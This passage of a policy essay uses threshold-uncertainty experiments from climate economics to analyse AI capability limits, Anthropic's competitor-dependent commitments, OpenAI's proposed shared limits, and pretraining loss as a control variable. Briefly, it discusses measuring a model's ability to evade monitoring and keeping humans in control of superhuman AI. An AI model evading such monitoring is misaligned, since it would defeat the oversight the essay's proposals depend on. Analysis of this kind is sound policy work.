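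Suppose a regulator applied the same structure to the cyber calculation, with invented limits of $1 billion and $100 billion a year. Vetted access would be below the lower limit at every baseline in the stated range. Public access would fall in the middle band if cybercrime costs $100 billion or $500 billion a year, so the developer would have to keep adding safeguards as long as they were worth their cost. Public access would be unacceptable only if cybercrime costs about $740 billion a year or more, which is near the top of the range.

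## Acting together when nobody knows where the limit is

A capability threshold protects people only if every leading developer keeps to it. When companies or countries face the same danger, each can leave the costly precautions to the others. Economists have found in laboratory experiments that cooperation is much more likely to fail when people don't know where the danger begins.

### Ten players and a shared disaster

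In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report on a game modeled on climate negotiations. Groups of ten people could pay to prevent a disaster that would cost every member money. Some groups knew both the size of the loss and the amount needed to prevent it, while others were unsure about one or both. Uncertainty about the loss made little difference, and groups nearly always avoided disaster, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much was needed to prevent it.

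Their next study, published in 2014, varied how uncertain the players were. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the rules. Each player received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips, with ten available at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first made nonbinding proposals and pledges, then bought their chips in a single round.

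In one treatment, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, players knew only a range centred on 150, with every value in it equally likely. Ten groups played each treatment:

| What players knew about the threshold | Average gain to the buyer from one more chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
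| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

### Why a wide range makes people hold back

The middle column follows from a simple rule. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w, each extra unit of effort within that range cuts the chance of disaster by 1/w. A player who would lose X in a disaster gains X/w on average, and a group of N players gains NX/w. If a unit costs c, each player holds back although all of them would gain whenever

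X/w < c < NX/w.

Cheap chips could supply at most 100 of the roughly 150 that a group needed, so the outcome depended on the expensive ones. An expensive chip cost its buyer a net €0.95, which was the €1 price minus a €0.05 return. With a range of 140–160, w is 20 and the chip was worth 15/20 = €0.75 to the buyer, so a selfish player would not buy it. It was worth €7.50 to the whole group, which also got €0.50 of the price back.

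If every player reasons this way, the total falls to the bottom of the range, where disaster is certain and even the cheap chips are wasted. Players who buy nothing each end with €16, but everyone would end with €32 if the group split the cost of 160 chips equally.

A player gains from buying an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips. The results fit this well, since no group succeeded with a range of 20 or more and some did with a range of 10. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted such a "dividing line" between success and failure.

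A narrow range makes cooperation stable once a group achieves it. With a known threshold, a player who withdraws one chip from a group at exactly 150 saves €0.95 and loses €15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". A narrow range doesn't guarantee success, however, because a player who expects the others to buy nothing has no reason to buy anything either.

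Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the narrow range helps. The stakes were also tiny compared with those a company or a country would face. The reasoning about incentives probably carries over to AI better than the success rates do.

### What later experiments found

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game chose only once, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. If a group contributed less than the threshold in total, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

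Before round six, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not restore cooperation, while $108–132 increased contributions and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. The timing may have mattered, because a group that had contributed nothing by then could raise at most $120 in the remaining rounds, too little to be sure of safety.

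Hurlstone and colleagues also report a consistent pattern from earlier experiments. When the threshold is uncertain, people pledge less than they propose for the group, and then contribute less than they pledged. Groups with an uncertain threshold still contribute more than groups with no threshold.

Other kinds of uncertainty don't have the same effect. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) reports an experiment where players knew the target but not when the game would end. They contributed early and responded more to what others gave, although they shared the burden less evenly. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022), groups of five had to reach a total of either 5 or 10. Players who didn't know the odds contributed about as much on average as players who did. The width of the range therefore seems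 to matter more than whether people know the odds.

### Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement about where AI capability thresholds lie, or whether a model has crossed one, can block joint action, as similar disagreement has in climate negotiations.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives a "collective action problem" as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research:

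- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
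- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The two commitments to delay make sense if the main danger comes from whichever company first builds a dangerous model. In the experiments, contributions added up, so every chip helped. But if one company stops while an equally advanced rival continues, the dangerous model may arrive almost as soon. A delay does more good when the company is well ahead or when all its rivals are careful too. This reasoning is weaker for misuse, where every unprotected model can add to the harm.

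The commitments don't cover the case where Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. This is probably the most dangerous kind of race, and it is likely to occur because it takes only one such competitor. If Anthropic had four competitors at its level, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know which case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it voluntarily paused releases in November.

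If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because other developers would anyway, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. If this is a major part of its reasoning, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument casually, but they don't stop developers from racing each other.

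Promises to match others can remove the dilemma in principle. In the game with a range of 140–160, if one other player promised to buy a chip for every chip you bought, each chip you bought would cut the chance of disaster by twice as much and be worth €1.50 to you, more than it cost. Anthropic's second commitment is weaker because it applies only after all the relevant competitors have shown they are careful. If every company adopted the same rule, they could all be careful or all be careless without anyone breaking a promise.

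### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

OpenAI wants companies to agree on common limits. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements "for better collective action". The company went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise in steps as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

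*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, while under common rules each company would know what its rivals have to do. But OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what evidence would be enough to pass the check.

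Some experimental evidence supports moving in steps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which groups also had to reach an intermediate target halfway through. This modestly increased their chance of reaching the final threshold, but everyone in the game knew what that threshold was.

An agreed limit also differs from a true limit because crossing it doesn't by itself cause a disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the fear of losing €15 kept successful groups cooperating, but a company that crosses an agreed limit faces no such automatic loss. The agreement can make cheating visible, but someone still has to punish it. Agreeing on a number also doesn't make anyone less uncertain about where the danger begins.

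### Pretraining loss as a control variable

For a common limit, companies need a common control variable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

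loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92. Perplexity expresses the same information as e^loss, which is 2.5 here. Lower is better for both.

Loss has advantages as a control variable. Unlike a count of computing operations, it reflects improvements in training methods. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a test with a fixed set of tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response.

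OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A safety buffer of 0.05 would have lasted 27 months at the earlier rate but would last less than four months at the new one.

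The cause of the change is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the jump may combine delayed improvements with a large increase in computing power. If so, the recent rate would be a poor guide to the next few years. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He doubts that the acceleration is just a measurement error, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text.

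### What a loss figure leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

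A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the figure by changing the training data or the test format. A limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could use a pause at the limit to find better training methods, and might then move well past the limit soon after the pause ended.

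Companies currently can't apply the same loss threshold because each measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare trends but not levels. A shared test text would help, but an independent party would have to keep it secret, because a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

Even a perfectly comparable loss would be a poor measure of danger, because it is averaged over all the text and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln(9)/100,000, or about 0.00002, which is a thousandth of a year's progress at the earlier rate. Loss also doesn't measure safeguards, who has access, or whether a model is inclined to attack without being asked.

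OpenAI proposes using loss alongside other tests. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than their choice of measure suggests. Loss can show early that a model is much stronger than its predecessor, so it seems most useful as a trigger for closer testing, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

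### How developers differ from players in the experiments

There are few leading AI developers, which should make agreement easier. With four companies instead of ten players, each precaution benefits the group only four times as much as it benefits the company taking it. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside these companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost each of the four companies $500 billion and everyone else a combined $18 trillion. Even if the companies cooperated perfectly, they would take only a tenth of the harm into account.

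Companies also gain more from failing to cooperate than the players did. Suppose players had also earned €1, for getting ahead of the others, for each expensive chip they declined to buy. Buying one would then have cost them €1.95 instead of €0.95. The range would have had to be narrower than 7.7 chips, so even 145–155 would have been too wide. Amodei (2026) describes a related tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that a leading company can do more to move others towards good practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

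Players in Hurlstone and colleagues' game saw what the others contributed in every round, but much of what AI companies do is secret. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and disclose what share goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They think basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that is right, a company would struggle to hide that it had not made such a large cut. Because the check measures how companies use their computing, it works even when nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous.

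Governments can also change the incentives directly. If a company would gain g by crossing an agreed limit, and a regulator would catch it with probability q and fine it F, crossing doesn't pay when

q × F > g.

This condition does not depend on w, the width of the uncertainty, so a government can enforce a limit even if nobody knows where the true limit lies, although it may put the limit in the wrong place. But if crossing were worth $5 billion and the chance of detection were one half, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small, so regulators would need much larger fines or the power to stop a training run.

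Some companies now ask for such laws. Amodei proposes legislation that includes independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing development. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, and for graduated limits on AI that conducts AI research autonomously. A company has less to lose by supporting a law if it expects the law to bind its rivals too.

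National laws don't bind developers abroad, so the United States and China are in much the same position as countries in a climate negotiation. Amodei wants the two to coordinate on safety, but he rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Governments as well as companies therefore stand to gain from going first.

Governments can still prepare for a crisis without agreeing on a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government responses across many AI scenarios and ranked them under rules reflecting different attitudes to risk. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The ranking is provisional because most of the responses had not been rated.
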